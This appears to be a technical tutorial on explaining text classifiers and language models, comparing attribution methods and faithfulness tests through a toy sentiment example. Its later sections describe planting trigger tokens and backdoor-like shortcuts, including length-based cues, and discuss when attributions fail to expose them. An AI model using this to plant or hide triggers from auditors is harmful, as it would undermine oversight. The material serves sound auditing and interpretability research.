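The first number in each pair is the attention weight. The second is the gradient with respect to the attention score, which training uses to adjust attention. The gradients sum to zero because raising every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged. Dividing each gradient by 1 − αⱼ gives exactly the deletion scores above, but only because the toy classifier is so simple.

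We can score each token by the length of its gradient vector, called the gradient norm. The scores here are 0.45, 0.71 and 0.95. The norm measures how sensitive the logit is to each token, but it is never negative, so it cannot distinguish words that support the label from words that oppose it.

Gradient times input does have a sign. It multiplies the gradient and the token's vector entry by entry and adds up the products:

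hⱼ · ∇ⱼs = αⱼsⱼ + αⱼ(sⱼ − s)aⱼ.

The scores are +0.20, +0.46 and −1.57. Their sum, −0.91, is close to the logit but not equal to it. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that attention heads generally cause such mismatches, so the attribution can give some heads too much credit and others too little.

Gradients can also approximate the effect of deleting a token. If we replace token j's embedding eⱼ with the embedding e₀ of a token that carries no meaning, the output s falls by approximately (eⱼ − e₀) · ∇ⱼs. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply this approximation to reward models, which are networks that grade a language model's reasoning. They divide each grade among the tokens without running the reward model once per token, then use the divided grades for training.

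The approximation assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the two embeddings. In a real network the rate can vary widely, and replacing a word is not a small change.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that a gradient can be zero for an input that matters. Its example uses ReLU, a common function in neural networks that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although raising it from 0 increased the output. The same can happen with a word that has made a classifier so certain that a slight change to the input no longer affects the output.

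Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the way. It needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for "no information". It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradients it meets:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt.

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, the full change in the output. For text, each xᵢ is one entry of a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of its entries' scores.

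Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the method from axioms, properties that any attribution should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently they compute it.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
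- Linearity: if one network's output is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Plain gradients fail the sensitivity axiom, as the example shows, but integrated gradients satisfy all five axioms. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the small changes along a line gives the total change from one end to the other. Other paths from the baseline to the input satisfy the axioms too. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same value.

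Integrated gradients give the three toy hidden states scores of +0.26, +0.21 and −1.47 when the baseline sets all three states to zero. The baseline's logit is 0, so the scores add up to the input's logit, −1.00.

Completeness holds for any baseline, so we have to choose one on other grounds. If we chose a baseline text that also had a logit of −1.0, the scores for the toy review would add up to zero. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros, which does not correspond to any word. They argue that this works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can stand for a completely unimportant word. But the points between zero and a real embedding do not correspond to words either, and the network was not trained on them.

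In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a series of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5 percent of the integral, and up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the right total and using more steps if they do not. This check catches numerical errors but not a poor baseline. They also used the method to find trigger phrases in a question classifier.

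### LIME

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. LIME, which Marco Túlio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a surrogate to the classifier's behaviour on variants of a single text.

1. Choose at random how many of the text's distinct words to remove, then choose which ones. As *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) points out, LIME removes every occurrence of a chosen word, so if "good" appears ten times, all ten disappear together.
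2. Repeat this many times and run the classifier on each variant. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) uses 1,000 variants.
3. Describe each variant by a list z of ones and zeros that records which words remain, and give variants closer to the original more weight.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from z, by minimising Σᵢ πᵢ(yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖².

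Here yᵢ is the output for variant i, and πᵢ is the variant's weight. The last term discourages large coefficients, and its λ is unrelated to the one in the attention scores. The coefficients β are the word scores.

The toy review has only eight variants, including the original and the empty text. We can assign the empty text a logit of 0. If we weight the variants equally and drop the last term, the fitted coefficients are +0.95, +0.70 and −2.45. The linear formula predicts a logit of −1.3 for the original review, whose actual logit is −1.0. The two differ because the classifier's output is not a sum of separate word effects, so no choice of coefficients can fit all eight variants.

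LIME needs no access to the network's internals, but drawing its variants at random adds a source of error. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME remains popular although its results can change from one run to the next. Sundararajan and colleagues note that LIME can miss an important feature if all the variants fall in a region where the output is flat.

Lopardo and colleagues worked out what LIME converges to for their attention classifier when the text is long and all its words are different. In their version, a placeholder token takes the position of each removed word. The score is then about

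βⱼ ≈ 1.5 × (αⱼsⱼ − α₀s₀),

where α₀s₀ is the contribution of a placeholder at the same position in a text made up only of placeholders. A word with a value of zero now gets a score near zero if the placeholder also contributes nothing. A poorly chosen placeholder could give the same word a large score, so LIME depends on a baseline too, even if its users never think of it as one.

### Shapley values

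Deletion tests a word's effect only while all the other words are present. The Shapley value averages its effect over every possible set of other words. If v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present, and n is the number of words, word i gets

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S without word i, and |S| is the number of words in the set. This is equivalent to adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each word causes.

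The three words in the toy review can be added in six orders. In two of them "acting" comes first and leaves the logit unchanged. When it comes second, it lowers the logit by 0.71 if it follows "lovely" and raises it by 2.5 if it follows "3/10". In the other two orders it comes last and adds 1.0 each time. Its average effect over the six orders is +0.63. The same calculation gives +0.88 for "lovely" and −2.51 for "3/10", and the three scores add up to −1.00.

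*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used set of methods based on Shapley values. It shows that six earlier methods, including LIME, explain an output as a sum of one score per feature, and that Shapley values are the only scores of this form with certain desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists these properties: the scores must add up to the output, absent features must get zero, and a feature whose effect grows in every context must not lose credit.

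This uniqueness holds only once v(S) has been chosen. Sarpong and Commey stress that the definition leaves this choice open and that it is often the most consequential step. One option fills the missing positions with reference words regardless of context. Another fills them with words that are likely given the remaining ones, and the two agree only if the words occur independently of each other. Suppose a classifier responds to "Kong" but not to "Hong". When "Kong" is missing after "Hong", the second option will usually put it back, so "Hong" receives credit for making "Kong" likely. The first option avoids this but produces texts that nobody would write.

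The exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, since a text of just 20 words has more than a million subsets. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several ways to approximate the values, such as sampling combinations of features or using the structure of a particular kind of model. The best-known method, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear formula much as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that the coefficients converge to the Shapley values.

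Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ even when both are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers and rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line between these points, x₁ is the smaller number, so the gradient for x₂ is zero and integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. Shapley values give each feature ½, because the feature added last causes the whole increase and each is last in one of the two possible orders. Deletion gives each feature 1, since setting either to zero brings the output back to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring their own answer to the Shapley values is somewhat subjective.

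### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the logit as the total amount of credit, or relevance, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At a step that only multiplies and adds, each input receives credit in proportion to its contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ))] × Rⱼ.

Here zᵢ is an input, wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to output zⱼ, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The rule is meant to keep the total the same from layer to layer, so that the tokens' scores add up to the logit. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as a gradient.

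Attention complicates this because it multiplies the attention weights by the values, and both depend on the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions. One, which I will call the fixed-attention rule, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all relevance through the values. In the toy classifier, this gives contributions of +0.2, 0 and −1.2.

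The other solution, AttnLRP, sends half the relevance through the values and half through the attention weights and softmax. It gives the toy words +0.10, +0.23 and −0.78, which add up to only −0.45 because its softmax rule does not preserve the total. Its developers attribute the missing part to softmax itself, which produces nonzero weights even when all the scores are zero.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found a more basic problem with splitting relevance in half. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12 to the 2 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). The credit depends on the order of multiplication even though the answer is the same, which violates implementation invariance. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give 8 to each factor in both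 cases.

You et al. also measured how closely several methods match deletion in BERT classifiers. The table shows the average correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Stanford sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relevance propagation with fixed attention | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The fixed-attention rule does best, although it leaves out part of the network's computation. The researchers traced AttnLRP's lower score on the Stanford sentences mainly to its softmax rule in the middle and later layers.

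However, a method that agrees with deletion scores isn't necessarily correct. In a test that removed words cumulatively from the IMDb reviews, both kinds of relevance propagation separated important from unimportant words about twice as well as the deletion scores did. This is probably because single deletions miss repeated evidence, which is common in long reviews.

### Why the methods disagree

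Every method applied to the toy review gives "3/10" the largest score, but they do not agree on the other two words.

| Method | What the score measures | lovely | acting | 3/10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Effect of removing the word from the full text | +0.50 | +1.00 | −1.29 | +0.21 |
| Gradient norm | Sensitivity to a slight change | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.95 | – |
| Gradient times input | Slope at the input, scaled by the token's vector | +0.20 | +0.46 | −1.57 | −0.91 |
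| Integrated gradients | Share of the change from the baseline | +0.26 | +0.21 | −1.47 | −1.00 |
| LIME, simplified | Slope of the best linear imitation | +0.95 | +0.70 | −2.45 | −0.80 |
| Shapley value | Average effect over all sets of other words | +0.88 | +0.63 | −2.51 | −1.00 |
| Relevance propagation, fixed attention | Share of the logit passed on through the values | +0.20 | 0 | −1.20 | −1.00 |

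These numbers are all calculated correctly. Removing "acting" changes the result a lot, even though the word adds nothing to the weighted average. Methods can disagree because they measure different things, so an auditor has to decide what to measure before choosing a method. To find out whether a spammer could gain by adding a phrase, for example, the auditor needs the effect of adding it, which a share of the logit does not provide.

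Other disagreements come from error. If two runs of LIME rank the words differently, at least one is inaccurate, because both estimate the same quantity. A gradient used to approximate the effect of deleting a word can also be a poor estimate. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements all at once, so better engineering will not remove every disagreement. Only experiments can settle which method is best at finding shortcuts.

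### Selecting a passage before classifying

Developers can also build a classifier that has to show which words it uses, instead of explaining a finished one. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) split the model into a generator and an encoder. The generator reads the whole text and selects a few words, called the rationale. The encoder then makes the prediction from those words alone.

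Nobody tells the generator which words to select. It and the encoder learn together by minimising

‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

Here zₜ is 1 if the generator selects word t and 0 otherwise. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises long selections. The third counts how often the selection starts or stops, so it favours connected phrases over scattered words. Since a choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, training draws random selections and makes those with a low loss more likely.

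Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, 96.3 percent of the selected words were in sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 80.6 percent for an attention model that selected about as many words. For palate, the figures were 80.2 and 65.3 percent.

These percentages measure plausibility. The model's structure provides a stronger guarantee, because a word that the encoder never receives cannot influence it directly. But the generator still reads the whole review, and the penalties do not prevent it, in principle, from working out the rating itself and signalling it to the encoder through its selection, for instance by selecting a comma for good beers and a full stop for bad ones.

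The selection can also contain a shortcut. Ratings of different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5 percent in the beer data, so words about smell help to predict the rating for appearance. Rewarding a generator only for accurate predictions and short selections does not stop it from selecting those words. The method would at least make such a shortcut visible. It requires training a new classifier, so it cannot explain one that is already trained.

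### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a review by producing a single token, such as "negative". The same methods then apply to that token's logit. Explaining the difference between two logits, such as "negative" minus "positive", is often more informative because words that raise both equally cancel out. Arras and colleagues used this approach to explain why a model preferred one form of a verb to another.

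Gradient methods remain attractive because deletion needs many runs of a large model. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) developed variants that measure a token's influence on the whole distribution of possible next tokens, or on the model's uncertainty. In deletion tests with six language models and two datasets, these variants did better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings.

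In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) studied language models trained to classify sentiment, hate speech and fake news. They broke down the sequence of hidden states into a few recurring patterns and ranked each token by how far it moved the hidden state along them. Their rankings matched the reference rankings much better than those from integrated gradients and SHAP did. However, they got the reference rankings by asking GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rank the words by importance for the label, so the comparison tests plausibility. The calculation also doesn't use the classifier's output, so a token can rank highly without affecting the decision.

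### Credit for generated text

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they give an answer. The usual quantity to explain is then the log-probability of the response, or of a part of it:

F = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the response's token at position t. A simple approach applies one of the methods above to each response token and adds up the scores of the prompt tokens. This misses any influence that passes through the response itself.

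Suppose a model reads the toy review, writes "The score is very low" and then answers "negative". An attribution for the answer might give 0.9 of the credit to the model's own sentence, 0.1 to "lovely acting" and none to "3/10". If we looked only at the credit given to words in the prompt, we would conclude that the rating played no part.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this with a method called CAGE. For each piece of the response, CAGE computes how much credit goes to earlier text, including earlier pieces of the response. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores for each piece add up to 1. The results form a graph with arrows from earlier text to later text.

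If the model's sentence in the example gives 0.8 of its credit to "3/10" and 0.2 to "lovely acting", we can pass the credit on. "3/10" receives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and "lovely acting" receives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. For a longer response, with all the direct shares in a table A, the sum over every path is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity table. The series ends by itself because credit can only flow backwards in time.

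Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods and tested it on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In deletion tests on mathematics problems, fact retrieval and multi-step questions, it improved on the simple sum in every comparison they report. They also measured whether the credit covered all the relevant sentences of a mathematics problem. CAGE scored higher in 17 of these 20 comparisons and slightly lower in the other three, which all used methods based on integrated gradients. This measure gives higher scores when credit is spread evenly over the relevant sentences, which assumes that the model relied on each of them about equally.

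CAGE's main drawback is that it discards negative scores. If the model had answered "positive" despite the rating, "3/10" would have counted against the answer, but CAGE would not show this. Walker and Ewetz report that keeping negative scores made the results worse, because positive and negative credit cancelled out or became unstable as it passed through the graph.

Two papers extend the idea of following credit backwards. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces it through the turns of a conversation with an AI agent and can use any of five attribution methods for the individual steps. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares attribution methods on models that reason about images. It records each model's reasoning once, including reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and keeps it fixed throughout the comparison.

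*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the negative scores by treating the whole response as one output. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-text token, holding the response fixed. It then divides the difference in F among the prompt tokens in a single backward pass.

Instead of the gradient at the input, each step uses the slope between the two runs. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), this slope is (1 − 0) / (2 − 0) = ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives x the full credit of 1. When attention weights P and values V both change, the rule is

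Δ(PV) = P̄ ΔV + ΔP V̄,

where Δ is the difference between the runs and the bar is their average. The scores always add up to the total change. For the toy review with an all-zero baseline, they are +0.27, +0.19 and −1.46, almost the same as those of integrated gradients, which need many more steps. But the rule for products still depends on the order of multiplication. With a baseline of zero, it divides 2 × 3 × 4 just as unevenly as AttnLRP does.

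Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B with tasks that require finding or combining facts in a long prompt. In a deletion test, its rankings did best on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace, another 2026 method that follows credit through the response, did better on the three tasks that asked for two, four or eight different keys hidden in the prompt. In four tasks where the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, DeltaTrace recovered 88 percent of the relevant tokens on average, compared with 77 percent for FlashTrace, 79 percent for AttnLRP and 30 percent for deletion. The two tracing methods took about the same time for 16 examples, 11.4 and 12.2 seconds in total.

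The deletion test may favour DeltaTrace somewhat, because it replaces words with the same end-of-text token that the method uses as its baseline. Deletion probably does poorly because the response is fixed. Once the model's reasoning contains a value from the prompt, the answer stays likely even if the original mention is removed. A score for a fixed response also doesn't show what the model would have written without the phrase, which requires generating a new response.

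## How can an attribution be tested when the right answer is unknown?

We can check any explanation of the toy classifier by hand, because we can see all its arithmetic. For a trained network, nobody has a list of the words it used. Researchers therefore test attributions in two main ways. They remove the highlighted words and measure how the output changes, or they train a network to depend on words they chose, so that they know the right answer beforehand.

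### Removing the highlighted words

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations, defines two scores for a set of highlighted words. Let x be the text, r the highlighted words, and m the probability the model gives to the label it chose for the full text.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words the model relied on should lower its confidence. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because it measures how far confidence falls when only the highlighted words are kept, and that drop should be small.

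The toy classifier labels "lovely acting 3/10" negative with a probability of 0.73. If we highlight one word at a time, the scores are:

| Highlighted word | Probability of "negative" without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability of "negative" from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.82 | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| acting | 0.88 | −0.15 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 3/10 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.98 | −0.25 |

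Both scores favour "3/10". A highlight on "acting", the word with the most attention, does badly on both.

When a text repeats its evidence, an attribution can do well on one score and poorly on the other. Suppose the reviewer writes "3/10" twice and the attribution highlights only one of them. The probability of "negative" is now 0.84, and removing the highlighted rating lowers it to 0.73, so comprehensiveness is only 0.11. The classifier still has the other rating as evidence. Sufficiency is still excellent at −0.14, because the highlighted rating is enough to explain the decision.

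Most attribution methods score every token instead of selecting a few. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and averaged the results. They also scored a random ranking, which is needed to interpret the other scores. On film reviews, the random ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.06 and a sufficiency of 0.33. Attention had 0.13 and 0.10, gradients 0.14 and 0.11, and LIME 0.19 and 0.09. On pairs of short sentences, attention had a sufficiency of 0.58, which is worse than the random ranking's 0.49.

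LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on all five datasets where the classifier was built on BERT. This may be partly because the test removes words, as LIME does.

Researchers still use tests of this kind on large language models, but they differ in what they replace the removed words with. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets the embeddings of either the top-ranked tokens or all the other tokens to zero, in models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Walker and Ewetz replaced whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Even within one test, a method's faithfulness score can rise merely because the altered text keeps more information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tries to remove this problem.

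### Texts unlike any the model has seen

The main objection to these tests, which also applies to deletion scores, is that the model may react to the damaged text instead of the missing words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 16 classification datasets in the usual way. They then replaced every word with the mask token, a placeholder that such models learn in their original training. Given only placeholders, a model should at least predict the most common class. On average, these models did worse than that, so their outputs for heavily masked texts were not a reasonable response to missing information.

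Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019. They removed the top-ranked features from the training data as well as the test data, trained a new network on what was left, and measured how much accuracy it lost. The new network was trained on inputs with gaps, so the gaps themselves no longer disrupt its predictions. But the procedure requires retraining for every attribution method and every share of removed words, and it tests a different network from the one in use.

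The new network can also learn from evidence that the old one did not use. For example, a classifier may rely only on written ratings in a dataset where bad reviews also contain the word "terrible". An attribution that highlights the ratings is correct. But if we delete the ratings and retrain, the new network learns to use "terrible", its accuracy barely falls, and the correct attribution looks unfaithful. An incorrect attribution can also look faithful, because when researchers compute attributions for the correct label, the pattern of gaps can reveal that label to the new network.

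Madsen and colleagues instead changed how the original classifier learns. During training, they left half of each batch of texts intact and masked a random share of each remaining text, from none to all of it. The resulting classifiers were as accurate on intact texts as ordinary classifiers, but needed roughly twice as many passes over the data. A statistical test of their hidden states found that masked texts now resembled the training texts. The researchers repeated this test for every attribution method, because masking a method's highest-ranked words is different from masking words at random.

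With such a classifier, they could measure faithfulness without retraining. They masked the top-ranked words step by step, recomputed the attribution after each step, and compared the loss of performance with the loss from masking random words. The score is the area between the two curves, so a random ranking gets zero. On the Stanford sentences, the results were:

| Method | With sign | Without sign |
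|---|---|---|
| Masking one word at a time | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Gradient norm | – | 12.2 |

Whether the scores had signs affected the result as much as the choice of method. A signed ranking puts the words that support the label first, and masking those can push the classifier to the opposite label, while an unsigned ranking mixes them with words that oppose the label. A search for the most damaging masking order reached 56.4, but it directly optimises the quantity that the test measures. Masking one word at a time has the same advantage to a lesser degree.

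This approach has to be part of training, so an auditor who receives a finished classifier cannot use it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend it to the pretraining of a large model. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B by masking a varying share of each text and having the model fill in the gaps, so the model learned to treat a mask as missing information. On benchmarks, it scored within about 10 percent of the average for open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

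The same paper splits faithfulness into two conditions:

- Agreement: the attribution predicts how the output will change under an intervention before anyone carries it out. If Δs is the actual change in the logit and Δ̂s the change implied by the scores, then |Δs − Δ̂s| ≤ ξ for some small tolerance ξ.
- Validity: the intervention is of a kind that the model met in training.

The toy classifier shows why the definition has to specify the kind of intervention. Relevance propagation with fixed attention gives "acting" a score of 0. This correctly predicts the effect of setting the word's value to zero, but it is off by one point if we delete the word.

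An attribution that matches the effect of deleting single words may not match the effect of deleting several together. In the review with two ratings, deleting either "3/10" alone raises the logit by 0.69. The two effects add up to 1.38, but deleting both ratings raises the logit by 1.98.

The common methods can each fail one of these conditions. Gradients can fail on agreement because they measure the effect of tiny changes, and removing a word is a larger change. Deletion scores agree with deletion by definition, but they fail on validity if the model wasn't trained on text with missing words, and most classifiers in use weren't.

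### Planting a shortcut

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) made sure that a classifier relied on certain tokens and then checked whether each attribution method ranked those tokens at the top. The test involved no deletion. They used three types of shortcut, all built from special tokens, here called A, B and C, that did not occur in the original data.

- Single token: A means that the label is 0, and B means that it is 1.
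- Token in context: A and B have these meanings only if C also appears in the text.
- Ordered pair: A before B means label 0, and B before A means label 1.

The two-token shortcuts imitate cues such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone says little and the order matters.

The researchers added each shortcut to three datasets: the Stanford sentences, with about 20 tokens each; IMDb film reviews, about ten times as long; and Wikipedia comments, of which 9 percent were toxic. To make a new example, they drew a text at random, inserted the shortcut tokens at random positions, and set the label according to the shortcut, regardless of what the text expressed. These examples made each dataset 20 percent larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some of the ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one token alone would be neither informative nor unusual.

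They then trained a BERT classifier and a bidirectional LSTM on each of the nine combinations and ran two checks on a test set in which every text contained the shortcut.

1. The classifier had to label nearly all these texts according to the shortcut. The lowest accuracy was 99.7 percent for BERT and 99.8 percent for the LSTM.
2. A classifier trained only on the original data had to do no better than chance on the same texts. All of them scored 50 percent.

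The first check shows that the classifiers learned a rule that gives the right labels, and the second shows that nothing else in the texts could have produced those labels. Together, they show that a correct attribution should pick out the planted tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the classifiers had also learned the original task.

The main measure was precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The table shows the range and average over the nine combinations. The placeholder for integrated gradients is the mask token in BERT and the unknown-word token in the LSTM. LIME uses the unknown-word token and 3,000 variants of each text, the setting that worked best overall on BERT.

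| Method | BERT, range | BERT, average | LSTM, range | LSTM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.98 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.44 | 0.35–1.00 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.65 | 0.71–1.00 | 0.84 |
| LIME | 0.59–1.00 | 0.83 | 0.66–1.00 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm, the simplest of these methods, found almost every planted token on BERT but came last on the LSTM. Its precision on the LSTM was mostly about 0.5 for the two-token shortcuts, which is what a method gets if it finds one token and misses the other. Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because each layer adds to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it, but they did not test this.

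A method can have good precision and still rank a planted token very low. The researchers also recorded how many of the top-ranked tokens one has to read to find all the planted ones. For the token in context in IMDb reviews, LIME had a respectable precision of 0.77 on BERT, but a reader would have needed the top 97 tokens on average to find both planted tokens. With the gradient norm, the top two were enough. This difference matters to an auditor because half of a two-part trigger does nothing by itself.

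Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. If we average the entries of a token's gradient vector instead of taking its length, positive and negative entries cancel, and precision on BERT drops to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues blame this choice for the poor results of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, whose attributions found a single planted token in the Stanford sentences only 12 to 13 percent of the time.

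The baseline mattered just as much for integrated gradients. For the ordered pair in the Stanford sentences, precision on BERT was 0.71 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.31 with a vector of zeros, and 0.14 with the padding token. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. The completeness check would not have shown which baseline was useful.

LIME on BERT usually did better when it replaced removed words with the unknown-word token rather than the mask token. This is probably because of the problem raised in the objection about unfamiliar texts. The mask token appears in BERT's original training but not in its training as a classifier, whereas the unknown-word token did appear when these classifiers were trained to classify.

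### Why the results do not single out one method

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm to anyone who uses BERT and wants to know whether a simple combination of tokens determines the label. Their data support that advice for BERT, but the LSTM results show that it does not apply to other networks. A method that works for one shortcut can also fail for another on the same network. On the LSTM, gradient times input would have looked perfect in a test limited to the single-token shortcut, where it found every token, but its precision was only 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut in IMDb reviews.

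The planted shortcuts also determined the label in every added example, whereas a natural cue such as "terrible" is often right but sometimes wrong, and competes with other words in the same text. This may be why the gradient norm did so well here and so poorly in the masking test on the Stanford sentences, where it scored 12.2 and masking one word at a time scored 51.6. The norm has no sign, so it can't show which label a token supports. This is a weakness when a text contains evidence for both labels, but not when one or two tokens determine the label. The two tests also used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

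Madsen, Reddy and Chandar object more generally that if faithfulness depends on the model and the task, a result for a classifier with a planted shortcut is weak evidence about the classifier somebody wants to explain. The protocol is still useful for calibration. An auditor can plant a shortcut of the suspected type in a copy of the training data, train a network of the same design, and see which method finds it. This requires an extra round of training, access to the data, and a guess about the type of shortcut. Because Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, small differences between methods in their tables are not a good reason to choose one over another.

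All three of their shortcuts consist of tokens, which a highlight can mark, but other cues, such as the length of the text, are not located in particular tokens. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients concentrated on the cue when it was a planted word, but spread over a whole region of the text when the cue was the text's length. A reader would struggle to infer a rule about length from that highlighting.

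Researchers have since planted triggers in larger language models, but mostly to study a particular attack or tool. No comparison of attribution methods on current models seems to be as broad as the one on BERT and LSTMs. The results above should therefore not guide the choice of method for a large language model without a new test.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Unlike Bastings and colleagues, an auditor usually doesn't know which tokens to look for, and may look only at texts that do not contain the trigger. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They worked with images, so their attributions were heatmaps that colour the important parts of a picture, and their results apply to text only by analogy.

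Their classifiers estimated age from X-rays of hands, graded X-rays of knees, or recognised dog breeds. The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They then added the signal to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as dependent on the signal if more than 85 percent of these images switched to the planted class, and as clean if fewer than 10 percent switched for each of the three signals.

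They compared heatmaps with a standard measure of visual similarity, on which values above 0.75 count as high and values from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. For the hospital tag in the hand X-rays, four attribution methods gave these results:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Dependent classifier, image with tag, compared with a map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
| Clean classifier, image with tag, compared with a map that marks only the tag | 0.46–0.61 |
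| Dependent and clean classifiers, image without tag | 0.35–0.75 |

The top row shows that someone who already suspects the tag can take an image with the tag, compute a heatmap for the planted class, and see the tag highlighted. Even this check was unreliable for the blurred background.

The middle row shows false alarms, where the heatmaps marked the tag to a fair degree even though the classifier did not depend on it. For dog breeds, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.81. A highlight on a suspicious feature is therefore a reason to test whether the classifier depends on it, but does not prove that it does.

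The last row concerns the auditor who has no suspicion and no image with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal the problem in this case. The numbers alone do not quite establish this, because for three of the four methods the similarity between the two classifiers' heatmaps was below 0.4, which counts as weak. But a user with only one classifier has nothing to compare its heatmaps with, and would not know which differences matter.

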